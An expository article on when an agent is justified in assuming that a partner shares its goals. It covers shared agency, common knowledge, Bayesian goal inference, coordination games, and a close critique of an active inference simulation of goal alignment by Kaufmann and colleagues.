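# Assuming That a Partner Shares One's Goals: When It Is Justified and How It Can Be Checked

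## What it means to assume a partner shares one's goals

People, animals and machines that work together often have to begin before any of them knows what the others want. An agent in this position can assume that its partner wants the same thing it does, and predict the partner's behaviour from that assumption. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied this assumption, mostly separately. They disagree about when it is justified and how far an agent can check it by watching what the partner does.

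Two searchers, A and B, are on a circular path in thick fog. Both want to reach a well somewhere on the path. A would be just as happy to reach a hut, which doesn't interest B, and B would be just as happy to reach a bridge, which doesn't interest A. They cannot talk. Each can tell how far away the other is and which way the other last stepped, but neither knows for certain where on the path it is. B starts walking clockwise. If B is heading for the well, its steps are a clue to where the well is, and A can use them to work out its own position. But if B is heading for the bridge and A assumes it is heading for the well, A will misjudge its own position and go astray.

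A computer simulation by Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, has the same set-up without the fog and the landmarks. Its agents can "align goals": each stops pursuing the target that only it wants and expects its partner to do the same. Kaufmann and colleagues concede that this may look artificial, because it implies a "leap of faith" about how the partner will behave.

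The well is a *shared goal*, an outcome both agents want to bring about, while the hut and the bridge are *private goals*. A's *partner model* is its representation of B's beliefs and goals, which A uses to predict and interpret what B does. The *alignment assumption* is that B pursues the goals it shares with A and not its private ones. Once A accepts this assumption, it *resets its expectations* by replacing its old model of what B wants, and so of what B will do, with one in which B heads for the well.

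In the simulation, each agent knows which goals are shared and which are private, so A already knows that B wants to reach the well. A does not know which of B's two goals B is acting on, so A can know all of B's goals and still be wrong about B's next step. The alignment assumption adds that B is acting on the shared goal. Goal alignment in the simulation combines two distinct changes, since A both decides to give up the hut and predicts that B will give up the bridge.

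### Goals, beliefs and behaviour

A goal is what an agent wants to bring about, a belief is what it thinks is true, and behaviour is what an onlooker can see. Philosophers connect the three with a rule they call the practical syllogism: if an agent wants *y*, and believes that doing *x* will bring about *y*, it will do *x*. *The practical other*, a paper on how people understand one another's actions, gives an example in which I hear your stomach groan, infer that you want food, assume you know that the cafeteria sells some, and predict that you will go there. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others, and to use them to learn from behaviour, *theory of mind*.

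Inferring a goal from behaviour is harder than predicting behaviour from a goal, because behaviour depends on both a goal and a belief, and the onlooker sees neither. B may walk clockwise because it wants to reach the well and believes the well lies that way. It may instead want to reach the bridge and believe the bridge lies that way. Or it may want to reach the well, exactly as A does, but be wrong about the direction and walk away from it.

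The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with an example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*. People are scattered about a park when it begins to rain, and each of them runs to a shelter in the middle. In a second scene, the same people make the same movements as members of a dance troupe performing a piece set in that park. Only in the second scene are they doing something together, and Searle concluded that the difference must lie in what the participants intend. Philosophers influenced by Elizabeth Anscombe may resist that conclusion, because they explain intention through intentional action rather than starting from a state of mind. On either view, an onlooker could not tell the two scenes apart from the movements alone.

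An agent can also deliberately hide what it wants. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* gives the example of house buyers who pretend to be uninterested to get a better price. Sellers who know this learn to ignore the buyers' apparent lack of interest.

### Senses of "sharing a goal"

In everyday speech, two people share a goal when they want the same outcome, but they may still disagree about how to achieve it or why it matters. Suppose two people want to paint their house together, but one wants it green all over and the other wants it purple all over. The philosopher Michael Bratman used cases like this to argue that acting together takes more than a common aim, because each participant must also intend that their detailed plans fit together. Searle gives an example of people who have the same aim but don't cooperate at all. Every graduate of a business-school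 class has read Adam Smith and intends to help humanity by pursuing his own interests. People can also act together for different reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, legislators from rival parties can pass a law together while each finds the other's reasons for it unacceptable.

In a much stricter sense, two agents share goals when they have identical payoffs. They value every possible outcome alike, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Economists and philosophers call this pure coordination. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes such a situation between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward at every step, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot's interests match the human's by construction, but the robot still has to find out what they are. The searchers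 in the fog are in nearly the opposite position, since they know each other's goals but cannot tell which one the other is pursuing.

The searchers share some goals but not others, as colleagues, neighbours and allies probably do in most cases. The alignment assumption matters here because a partner could act on either the shared goals or its private ones. If payoffs were identical, the partner would have no private goal to tempt it, and if the goals did not overlap, it would have no shared goal to fall back on.

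Finally, two people may want the same thing, each for himself. Two passengers heading for the last free seat on a train would describe their goal in the same words, "to sit there", yet one of them wants A to be sitting and the other wants B to be sitting. This is conflict, and an agent that mistakes it for a shared goal will predict help and meet an elbow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the same problem with coffee. A robot that watches people in the morning could easily learn that they want coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee. What the designers need is a robot with the aim that the *human* gets some. A useful check is to write the goal out with the names in it and see whether both parties want that one sentence to come true. (Wanting the same thing each for oneself need not end in a fight. Searle's picnickers each want to keep dry, and the shelter has room for them all.)

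### One assumption, two assumptions, and common knowledge

The assumption that a partner shares one's goal is a belief held by one agent. A may assume that B will head for the well while B doesn't know this and doesn't assume the same about A. The assumption is mutual if B makes it too, but each may still think that it is the only one making it. A would then expect B to head for the well and also to be wary of A. Those two expectations are in tension if B's choice depends on what B expects of A.

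Common knowledge is a stronger condition that removes that tension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) introduces it with a class whose instructor is running late. If every student has privately heard that he will be late, the fact is *mutual knowledge*, though each student may think she alone knows. Then one of them says aloud, "Peter told me he will be late again." The fact is now *common knowledge*, because everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Let K¹(*p*) stand for "everyone knows *p*" and, for *m* ≥ 2, let Kᵐ(*p*) stand for "everyone knows Kᵐ⁻¹(*p*)". Then *p* is common knowledge when Kᵐ(*p*) holds for every *m*.

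The extra levels change what people can work out. Suppose two diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each diner can see everyone's face except her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped her face. Both messy diners already knew that someone was messy, because each could see the other. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy diner now reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce anywhere, realized that she was the messy one, and wiped her face. She did not, so both must be messy, and at the second ring both wipe their faces. The announcement told nobody a new fact about the sauce, but this reasoning could not have started without it.

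When something is common knowledge, each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. David Lewis, who gave the first full philosophical analysis of the idea in 1969, argued that this does not demand too much of finite minds, because people need only have *reason* to believe each layer, and one suitably public event can supply all those reasons at once. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what people hold in common this way may not be knowledge, or even true. Likewise, two partners can each have good reason to believe that they share a goal, and that the other believes it too, and both be mistaken.

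### Bayes' rule

An agent that would rather find out than assume needs a way to move from what its partner does to what its partner wants. The standard tool is Bayes' rule. Let *G* be the hypothesis that B is making for the well, and let *x* be something A sees B do. Then

P(*G* | *x*) = P(*x* | *G*) × P(*G*) / P(*x*)

On the right, P(*G*) is the *prior*, the probability that A gave the hypothesis before observing *x*. P(*x* | *G*) is the *likelihood*, the probability that B would do *x* if the hypothesis were true. P(*x*) is the total probability of seeing *x*, summed over every hypothesis that A takes seriously. P(*G* | *x*) is the *posterior*, the probability A should give the hypothesis afterwards. A should raise the probability of a hypothesis to the extent that *x* was more probable under it than under its rivals.

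For example, suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be heading for the well or the bridge, and B steps in the right direction 80 per cent of the time. If the well lies clockwise from B and the bridge lies the other way, one clockwise step raises the probability of the well from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94. If both places lie clockwise, the same two steps leave the probability at 0.5, because B would be equally likely to take them with either destination. If A treats the alignment assumption as certain, the prior for the shared goal is 1, and the posterior stays at 1 however many steps B takes in the wrong direction.

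Psychologists apply the same rule to people who watch other people. In *inverse planning*, as *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* describes it, a model first simulates how a roughly rational agent with given beliefs and goals would act, and then inverts the simulation to ask which beliefs and goals probably produced the action. When the unknown in question is a goal, this is *goal inference*. Emotional reactions can feed the calculation as well. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* gives the formula

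P(*b*, *d* | *e*, *o*) ∝ P(*e* | *b*, *d*, *o*) × P(*b*, *d*)

where *b* and *d* are an agent's beliefs and desires, *o* is an outcome, *e* is the emotion it produces, and the sign ∝ ("is proportional to") lets one leave out the denominator. If B reaches the well and looks pleased, it probably wanted to be there. If it looks surprised, it probably thought it was somewhere else. That helps with the trouble noted earlier, that a step on its own cannot separate a wrong goal from a wrong belief.

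### Two games

Knowing a partner's goals does not always settle what the partner will do, and two small games make this plain. In each, two players choose at the same moment without talking, and both know all the payoffs. The number before the comma is A's payoff and the number after it is B's. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, discuss both at length. The simpler one is Hi-Lo:

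| | B chooses High | B chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players receive the same payoff in each cell, so they share a goal in the strictest sense. Almost anyone would choose High, but it is the better choice for A only if B is likely enough to choose it too, and B faces the same problem. Both players choosing High is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither would gain by changing their choice alone, and so is both choosing Low. Standard game theory has no accepted way to choose between the two equilibria.

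The other is the Stag Hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. The version below is by the economist Robert Aumann:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both hunters most prefer to hunt stag together, which gives them 9 each. If only one hunts stag, he gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 8. If both hunt hare, they get only 7 each. Gold and Colman suggest that this may be because both could end up chasing the same hare, which would add a little competition to a game where the hunters' interests mostly align. A hare hunter always gets at least 7, so a hunter who is sure that his partner would prefer the stag may still doubt that his partner will go after it.

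### Four views of the step

An agent may come to act on the alignment assumption in four main ways. A modeller can build it in, as Kaufmann and colleagues did, so that the agents expect from the start that each will pursue the shared goal. An observer can treat it as a hypothesis and use Bayes' rule to update its probability as the partner acts. The partners can reason as a team, each working out which combination of actions would be best for the pair and then doing its own part. Or an agent can *accept* the assumption, taking it as given when deciding what to do, whether or not it believes that the partner shares its goal.

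## Building shared goals into the model

A modeller who wants to study cooperation can make the agents assume that they are cooperating. On this view, the alignment assumption is a modelling choice that needs no support from the partner's behaviour. The modeller defends it by showing that it lets the agents do things they otherwise could not. Kaufmann and colleagues defend their leap of faith this way, arguing that accepting it makes the task easier.

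They wanted to know which abilities individuals need before a group can perform better than its members' separate abilities would suggest. So they built a very simple world with two agents and added abilities one at a time.

### How the agents perceive and act

The agents follow *active inference*, a theory that explains perception and action as the same kind of probability calculation. Most models of choice represent an agent's beliefs as probabilities and its goals as payoffs, but an active inference agent uses probabilities for both (*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction*, 2024). If its goal is to be in a certain place, it represents that goal as a distribution that gives a high probability to being there. It then infers which action it would most probably have taken if it had already achieved the goal, rather than calculating which action would achieve it.

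The quantity that the agent tries to reduce is *free energy*. In the simulation, this measures how far one probability distribution, *q*, is from another, *p*:

D(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*i*) × ln( *q*(*i*) / *p*(*i*) )

The sum runs over every place *i* where the agent might be. D is zero when the two distributions are identical, and large when *q* gives a high probability to places that *p* almost rules out. At each step, the agent chooses the move that it calculates will bring its belief about its position closest to its target position. It then revises its belief to fit its sensor readings. For an agent on its own, this revision is Bayes' rule plus a shift of one cell if it has moved.

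### Two agents on a ring

*A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley, 2015) presents a single agent of this kind, which searches a one-dimensional world for the place where a chemical is most concentrated. Kaufmann and colleagues extended this model to two agents that share a ring of 60 cells. At each step, an agent stays where it is or moves one cell. Like the searchers in the fog, it can observe its partner's distance and last move but not its own position. It also receives a chemical signal that is either on or off.

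The agents differ in how well they sense the chemical. The signal is most likely to come on near the middle of the environment, where the strong agent detects it with a probability of 0.99 and the weak agent with only 0.05. The strong agent can therefore find its position unaided, while the weak agent is almost blind. Each agent has two equally desirable targets, one shared and one private. The shared target is at cell 30, and the private targets are at cell 15 for the strong agent and cell 45 for the weak agent.

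The weak agent does have a way around its poor sensor. If it could tell which cell the strong agent was in, it could add the distance between them and get its own position. It uses a partner model for this. The model takes the partner's desires as known and predicts that the partner will stay in a cell *c* with probability

P(stay at *c*) = 0.9 × (desire for *c*) / (desire for the partner's favourite cell)

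The model divides the remaining probability between the two neighbouring cells, in proportion to how much the partner wants to be in each. A partner that stops is therefore probably standing on a target, and a partner that keeps moving in one direction is probably approaching one.

The formula includes the partner's desires but not its beliefs about where it is, so the weak agent expects its partner to move as though it knew its own position. Kaufmann and colleagues warn of "the blind leading the blind", in which a weak agent follows a strong one that is overconfident about its destination. Both agents could want to reach cell 30 and still end up somewhere else.

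Kaufmann and colleagues use a parameter α, which they call *alterity*, to set how much an agent relies on its partner model to estimate its own position. Suppose the distance to the partner and the partner model together imply that the weak agent is certainly in cell 35. With α = 0.2, the value in the main simulations, the weak agent treats this as evidence favouring cell 35 over any other cell by only 16 to 1. With α = 0, the evidence favours no cell over another, so the partner's behaviour doesn't affect the estimate. The strong agent has α = 0 throughout, because the weak agent's wandering would only mislead it.

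### Dropping the private goals

A partner with two targets could be standing on either of them when it stops. Kaufmann and colleagues' remedy is for each agent to give up the target that it does not share. Two lines of the model do this, numbered 5 and 6 in the preprint and 6 and 7 in the journal version:

own desires ← shared desires + (1 − γ) × own private desires

partner's expected desires ← shared desires + (1 − γ) × partner's private desires

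The arrow means that the expression on the right replaces the quantity on the left. The first line changes what the agent wants, and the second resets its expectations of its partner. γ is the degree of alignment between the two agents. Private goals count in full at γ = 0 and disappear at γ = 1.

The preprint by Kaufmann and colleagues and the journal version both give γ = 0 for an agent that cares equally about its two targets and also for one that cares only about the shared target. The second value is a misprint and should be 1, as the formula implies and the simulation settings confirm.

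Intermediate values of γ can have a large effect because the model stores desires on a logarithmic scale from −10 to 0. Suppose each goal is a single cell with the value 0 and every other cell has the value −10. After the formula is applied and the results are converted to probabilities, the shared target is e^(10γ) times as attractive as the private one. This ratio is 1 at γ = 0, about 150 at γ = 0.5, and about 22,000 at γ = 1. An agent with γ = 0.5 would therefore already expect its partner to ignore its private target almost completely. Kaufmann and colleagues ran the simulation only at 0 and 1, so they did not test whether a small amount of alignment would produce most of the effect of full alignment.

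This is a leap because the agent knows the partner's private target, which appears in the second line, but multiplies it by zero at γ = 1. Neither line includes anything the partner has done. The agent never estimates γ from the partner's behaviour, and γ stays the same whatever the partner does later.

Because the same γ appears in both lines, an agent that gives up its own private target must also predict that its partner will do likewise. A cautious agent might go for the shared target while keeping an open mind about its partner, but no setting of γ produces such an agent. (Whether an agent can rationally change its beliefs in this way is a separate question from whether the change helps.)

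### An example with a stationary partner

Suppose the cells are numbered clockwise. The strong agent stops, and the weak agent sees that it is five cells clockwise of its partner.

Before the reset, the partner model has two peaks, at 30 and 15, and a stationary partner fits both equally well. The weak agent is at 35 if the partner is at 30, and at 20 if the partner is at 15. With no other evidence, it should give each possibility a probability of one half.

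After a full reset, the partner model has a single peak at 30, so the weak agent concludes that its own position is 35. If the strong agent has gone to the shared target, this is correct, and the reset has removed the weak agent's doubt with no loss of accuracy. But if the strong agent is at 15, the weak agent is actually at 20, and its estimate is off by 15 cells, a quarter of the way round the ring.

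The weak agent will then try to reach the shared target by walking five cells anticlockwise. This takes it to cell 15, where it stops next to its partner and wrongly believes that both of them are at 30. It can't detect the mistake from its partner's behaviour, because a partner that had reached 30 would also stay put. Its own sensor is little help, since the signal is off at least 95 per cent of the time wherever the agent stands. The weak agent had good reason to be unsure before the reset, and the reset has made it confident in a false belief.

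### Results of the four models

Kaufmann and colleagues compared four versions of the simulation and ran each 180 times, three times from every starting cell. In versions with theory of mind, only the weak agent had it, with its α set to 0.2. Either both agents had goal alignment or neither did.

| | Weak agent has theory of mind | γ | Weak agent's performance | Pair's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
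| **Model 1** | No | 0 | Slower and less accurate than the strong agent | Baseline |
| **Model 2** | Yes | 0 | Faster than in Model 1 | No clear improvement |
| **Model 3** | No | 1 | Slower than in Model 2 | Better than in Models 1 and 2 |
| **Model 4** | Yes | 1 | Clearly improved | Best of the four |

Theory of mind alone helped the weak agent but not the pair. In Model 2 the weak agent's final belief had two sharp peaks, as expected if it was learning from a partner that might be at either of two targets. Both agents still went to their shared and private targets about equally often, which Kaufmann and colleagues suggest is why the pair did no better.

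Alignment by itself had the opposite effect. The pair performed better in Model 3 because the agents favoured the shared target, but the weak agent still had to find that target with a very poor sensor. Only Model 4 gave it both a partner heading for a single place and the means to learn from that partner's movements. In one typical run of 200 steps, the strong agent worked out its position after 25 to 50 steps and soon settled on the target. The weak agent wandered until about step 150, when it made sense of its partner's behaviour and began to converge on the target too.

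Kaufmann and colleagues describe these simulations as exploratory, designed to generate ideas rather than test hypotheses. They report a similar pattern for Models 2 and 4 when the weak agent's α is 0.5 instead of 0.2. The individual and collective scores measure different things. An agent does well individually if it ends up close to either of its targets. The collective measure is a free energy for the whole system, which is lowest when the agents gather at the system's expected location, which Kaufmann and colleagues link to the shared goal. An agent that succeeds individually by reaching its private target therefore counts as a failure on the collective measure. Removing the private targets removes this way to fail, so some of the collective improvement in Model 3 comes from how the researchers defined success.

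Model 3 also provides no evidence about the leap of faith. Both of its agents have α = 0, so neither uses its partner model to work out its own position, and changing the partner model cannot change where either agent goes. All the improvement comes from the first line of the alignment rule, in which each agent gives up its private target. The weak agent in Model 4 is the only one that resetting expectations can affect.

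Even there, the leap's contribution is hard to isolate, because Model 4 differs from Model 2 both in what the agents want and in what the weak agent expects. A fifth simulation could separate the two changes. Both agents would give up their private targets, but the weak agent would still think its partner might be heading for 15. If it did nearly as well as in Model 4, the leap would be almost unnecessary, since the benefit would come from what the partner does. The example of the stationary partner suggests that the leap does help, because without it the weak agent cannot tell whether a partner that has stopped is at 15 or 30. But the four models don't show how much it helps.

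Kaufmann and colleagues were surprised that the weak agent in Model 4 ended up with a more sharply peaked belief than the strong agent, despite its far worse sensor. When a reviewer asked about this, their best guess was that it was an artefact of repeated theory-of-mind reasoning. The strong agent reaches the target early and stays close to it, and the weak agent grows more confident with every step it watches. The weak agent's confidence was mostly justified in these runs because the strong agent's only target was the shared one, but it would have become just as confident if the strong agent had stayed at cell 15.

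### How far the results justify the assumption

In every run with alignment, both agents follow the same rule with the same γ, so whenever the weak agent expects its partner to have given up cell 15, the partner has done so. The assumption of shared goals is true by construction, and no run tests what happens when it is false.

The simulations therefore support the claim that if two partners both drop their private goals, and each expects the other to, they can do better than if neither does. Kaufmann and colleagues hoped to find a plausible lower bound on the abilities that individuals need for collective intelligence, and for that purpose they can reasonably stipulate what the agents do and see what follows. But an agent cannot use the result as a reason to trust its partner. It does not have the modeller's knowledge that γ is 1 for both agents, which she has because she set it. When the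 agent meets a stranger, the benefits of being right about the stranger do not make the agent more likely to be right.

Kaufmann and colleagues also compare full alignment to two partners who have thoroughly explored each other's targets and agreed to pursue the one they have in common. After such an agreement, "leap of faith" would be too strong a phrase, because each partner would have the other's word to rely on. But the simulated agents exchange no messages and are aligned from the first step. The model therefore includes the result of an agreement, but neither the exchange that would give each agent a reason to rely on it nor the possibility that one of them breaks it.

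Kaufmann and colleagues criticise existing simulations for making collective behaviour a "predestination", in some cases by writing it into the agents as a prior, and they present their own agents as cooperating without constraints from outside. This is in some tension with setting γ to 1, which gives each agent a fixed prior about its partner. In the journal version, they acknowledge that the modellers assign the shared goals from outside, and they leave to future work how such goals might emerge from interaction. The weak agent does gradually find its position by watching the strong one, and nobody wrote that process into the simulation. This result is real, but it depends on the strong agent going where the weak agent assumes it will.

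Kaufmann and colleagues also mention that alignment can fail to help, or do harm, even when the assumption is true. If the agents share all their targets, there are no private ones to drop. For example, if two people would both be happy to meet at either the station or the library, assuming that they want the same thing doesn't tell them which place to go to. Alignment may also make the peaks in the agents' desires narrower and harder to find. An agent approaches a target partly by moving towards cells that it wants more than its current one, and a very narrow peak doesn't guide it in this way until it is almost there.

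Kaufmann and colleagues also suggest that, in a larger model, learning or selection could adjust γ over many runs instead of leaving the modeller to choose it. They expect that the system would settle on values above zero, and that γ would rise where the agents' final beliefs fit the actual locations of their targets. An agent with a high γ would then have inherited a habit that had worked in the past. That would be a better reason than convenience to assume shared goals, provided that new partners resemble the old ones. But they did not run this larger model. They also define γ for the pair, so selection would raise or lower it for both agents at once, and would never favour an agent that kept its private goal while its partner assumed it had given that goal up.

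Their remark that alignment becomes "a natural capability" when the system is viewed as a whole has a similar problem. It may well be natural for members to pursue their group's goal if the group has one, but in this simulation the modellers wrote the system's expectations themselves and left its actions undefined. *As One and Many* (2025), which surveys active inference models with several agents, reports no earlier work that reconstructed an emergent group agent's model of the world. Without such a reconstruction, the group's goal is another assumption the modellers made.

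### Models in which partners can differ

Later work in active inference relaxes some of these assumptions. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its own weight, λ, for how much it cares about its partner's results. At λ = 0 the agent cares only about its own payoff, and at λ = 1 only about its partner's. A separate part of the model predicts what the partner will do, so an agent can care about a partner without expecting anything in return.

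The agents play a repeated *Prisoner's Dilemma*. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose an agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability *p*. Weighing the two players' payoffs by 1 − λ and λ, it scores cooperation above defection in a single round when

λ > (1 + *p*) / 5

An agent with λ above 0.4 therefore prefers to cooperate whatever it expects its partner to do. A purely selfish partner can defect every round and collect 5 points each time, while the agent gets none.

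Albarracin and colleagues' simulations support this. Two agents with sufficiently high and similar weights kept cooperating, but when the weights were very different, the less caring agent systematically exploited the other. Kaufmann and colleagues did not test such mismatched pairs. Agents that did not care about their partner (λ = 0) did not start to cooperate even when they could learn to predict its behaviour. The parallel with Kaufmann and colleagues' work is only partial, because λ changes what an agent values, not what it expects. The exploited agent may predict each defection correctly and still cooperate, which corresponds to giving up one's private goal for a partner that keeps its own. The weak agent that stops at cell 15 instead has a false belief about where it is.

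In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) object more generally that most active inference models of cooperation assume that all agents share one model of the world, including its goals. Their agent keeps its partner's beliefs and goals separate from its own. They tested it on a three-by-three grid where two agents start at opposite corners and must swap places. Without theory of mind, both took the shortest route through the centre, collided and got stuck. When one agent had theory of mind, it avoided the collision by going around, because it expected the other to pursue a goal of its own and therefore to go through the centre.

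Despite this success, the weak agent on the ring still needs the leap of faith. Each agent on the grid has only one destination, which makes its route easier to predict. The strong agent on the ring has two, so a separate and accurate model of its desires would still leave the weak agent with both possibilities. An agent can manage without the alignment assumption when its partner has a single known goal, but it needs either the assumption or more evidence when its partner has several.

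In *Interactive inference*, Maisto and colleagues (2022) make a weaker assumption. Their agents assume they have a joint goal, such as pressing the red button or the blue one, but do not know which it is. Each infers the goal from the other's movements and chooses its own movements to make its intentions easy to read. Two agents with no strong preference can settle on a button this way without a leader. Pitliya and colleagues object that this still assumes identical goals, which cooperating agents do not always have. An agent that rules out private goals from the start will treat everything its partner does as evidence about the joint goal, even if the partner has no interest in the buttons.

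## Treating shared goals as a hypothesis

An agent that assumes from the start that its partner has no private goals cannot discover that the assumption is wrong. On the second view, the agent never needs to make that assumption. A can assign a probability to B heading for the well and revise it as B moves, as it would for any other fact it is unsure of.

This view is attractive mainly because A can act without being certain. In the ring example, the strong agent has stopped five cells anticlockwise of its weak partner. After Kaufmann and colleagues' reset, the weak agent is sure that its partner is at the shared target, cell 30, and that it is at cell 35 itself. If it instead skipped the reset and gave the shared target a probability of 0.7, it would think it was at cell 35 with probability 0.7 and at cell 20 with probability 0.3. Walking anticlockwise would still be its best choice, so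 it would make the same first move as an agent that had taken the leap of faith. On this view, the only difference is that it would keep checking, with enough doubt for later evidence to correct it.

### Inverse planning

To use Bayes' rule, A needs a likelihood: how probable is it that B would take this step if it were heading for the well? In inverse planning, the observer answers by assuming that B plans. For each goal *g* that B might have, the observer works out a value Q(*s*, *a*; *g*) for every action *a* open to B in state *s*. This is the total reward B can expect if it does *a* now and makes its best choices afterwards. The observer then converts values into probabilities:

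P(*a* | *s*, *g*) = exp(β × Q(*s*, *a*; *g*)) / Σ exp(β × Q(*s*, *a*′; *g*))

The sum runs over all the actions *a*′ that B could take. If one action is worth one unit more for the goal than another, B is e^β times as likely to take it.

The *rationality parameter* β describes what the observer believes about B's planning. In *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019), an observer with β near 0 thinks B acts at random, and one with a very large β thinks B always finds the best action. At β = 1, an action worth one unit more than another is 2.7 times as likely, and at β = 5 it is about 150 times as likely. A value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

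A goal in this formula can also concern another agent. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) used inverse planning to infer from an agent's actions whether it is trying to help or hinder another. Even young infants can make this judgement, for instance when one agent tries to climb a hill or open a box and another helps or gets in the way.

### A partner that steps the wrong way

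Suppose that A can see where B is, that the well lies clockwise from B and the bridge anticlockwise, and that B moves one step at a time in either direction. The shared goal is the well, and β is 1. If B is heading for the well, a clockwise step is worth 1.39 more to it than an anticlockwise one. If B is heading for the bridge, an anticlockwise step is worth 0.85 more. The formula then gives an anticlockwise step a probability of 0.2 if B is heading for the well and 0.7 if B is heading for the bridge.

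A starts with a probability of 0.7 that B is pursuing the shared goal, and B steps away from the well. By Bayes' rule, A's new probability is

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.4

A second step away lowers the probability to 0.16. If B then turns round and takes two steps towards the well, the probability rises to 0.34 and then 0.58. A has changed its mind twice in four steps without having to commit itself.

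How fast A changes its mind depends on β. With β at 0.5, the first step away would lower the probability from 0.7 only to 0.56, and with β at 2 it would lower it to 0.14. An observer who overestimates a clumsy partner's competence will therefore mistake its slips for signs of a private goal, while one who expects clumsiness will be slow to notice a partner that is pursuing a different goal.

If A's prior is 1, the same calculation gives

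(1 × 0.2) / (1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.7) = 1

If an agent starts with a prior of 1 that its partner shares its goals, no amount of evidence can change its mind, because the rival hypothesis starts at zero and multiplying zero by a likelihood leaves it at zero. An agent with a high prior below 1 can still learn that it was wrong. If it starts at 0.99, its confidence falls below one half after four steps away from the well, and if it starts at 0.999, this takes six.

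Such an agent still has to explain the steps, so it will change some other belief. A may decide that B is lost or plans poorly. On the ring, the weak agent is unsure of its own position, so it revises its belief about that instead and comes to believe it is at cell 35 when it is at cell 20.

### Where the prior comes from

A has to get the 0.7 from somewhere other than Bayes' rule. If A has had many partners in similar situations and seven in ten of them went for the shared goal, it can use that proportion, provided that B is like the others. A can also base its estimate on B's role, because an agent that has never met a particular nurse or co-pilot may still know what nurses and co-pilots usually try to do. Shum and colleagues suggest that people dealing with large groups rely on visible signs of membership, such as dress or language. These cues would quickly narrow down who might be working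 with whom, but they warn that the cues could also lead to bias.

An agreement raises the probability that a partner shares one's goal only if a partner with other plans would have been less likely to make it. Suppose B promises to head for the well. If B would promise this with probability 0.95 when it meant to go and 0.5 when it didn't, A's probability that they share the goal rises from 0.7 to about 0.82. If B would promise this either way, the probability stays at 0.7.

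When A knows nothing about B, it still knows something about itself. In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that one's own preference is a sample of one from the population and that it is reasonable to use it as such. Let θ be the proportion of people who have a certain preference. Someone with no idea how common it is might start with a uniform prior, on which every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She then observes one person who has the preference, namely herself. Larger values of θ make this observation more probable, so her posterior density becomes 2θ, and the probability that the next person shares her preference is

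∫ θ × 2θ dθ = 2/3

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Psychologists have long called the tendency to see one's own views as common the *false consensus effect*, as if it were simply a mistake. Dawes (1999) objects that correlation is symmetric. If the frequency of a trait in a population tells us something about a single member, then a single member tells us something about the frequency, and this remains true when the member is oneself.

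The argument gives a poor estimate for anyone in a minority. If 30 per cent of people hold a view and everybody reasons as Dawes recommends, both sides will estimate that two thirds of people agree with them. The majority will be off by about 3 percentage points and the minority by about 37. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that false consensus effects are much more pronounced among people in a minority. The arithmetic shows that a difference like this would appear even if everyone reasoned correctly.

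One's own preference also loses most of its value as evidence once there is other evidence. Someone who has met 20 people, only 4 of whom share her preference, should estimate a 5/22 chance, or 0.23, that the next person shares it. Counting herself as a twenty-first observation raises this only to 6/23, or 0.26.

The argument fails if A and B do not come from the same population in the relevant respect. A house seller who wants a high price has no reason to think that the buyer probably wants one too. Even when the argument succeeds, it shows only that B probably has the same *kind* of desire as A. People can have the same kind of desire without sharing a goal, like the two passengers who both want the last free seat.

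The argument is of little help to the searchers in the fog. A already knows what B wants, and needs to know how an agent with a shared goal and a private goal chooses between them. A is such an agent, but it is equally happy with either goal, so it can learn nothing from its own case until it has chosen.

### Inferring whether a partner is cooperating

In *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016) built an agent that tries to find out whether its partner is cooperating. Two players move coloured circles around a grid. A player earns ten points for reaching a square of its own colour and loses one for each attempted move. The round ends as soon as either player arrives, so both can score only if they arrive on the same turn. No single move counts as cooperating. In one game, for example, both players score if each takes a route along the side, but if both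 try the shorter route through the middle, they collide and only one scores.

The agent works out how a partner would move in each of two modes. A cooperative partner plans as if a single "group-agent" controlled both players and maximised

*w* × (player 1's payoff) + (1 − *w*) × (player 2's payoff)

It then does its own part of that plan. A competitive partner maximises its own payoff, assuming that the other player will head straight for their own square and ignore everyone else. After each round, the agent uses Bayes' rule to compare how well the two modes explain its partner's actions. It can then respond in kind, for instance by cooperating with a partner that seems to be cooperating. The inference is harder in games where the players' interests coincide, because both may score just by luck. In a social dilemma, only the cooperative mode explains why both players scored.

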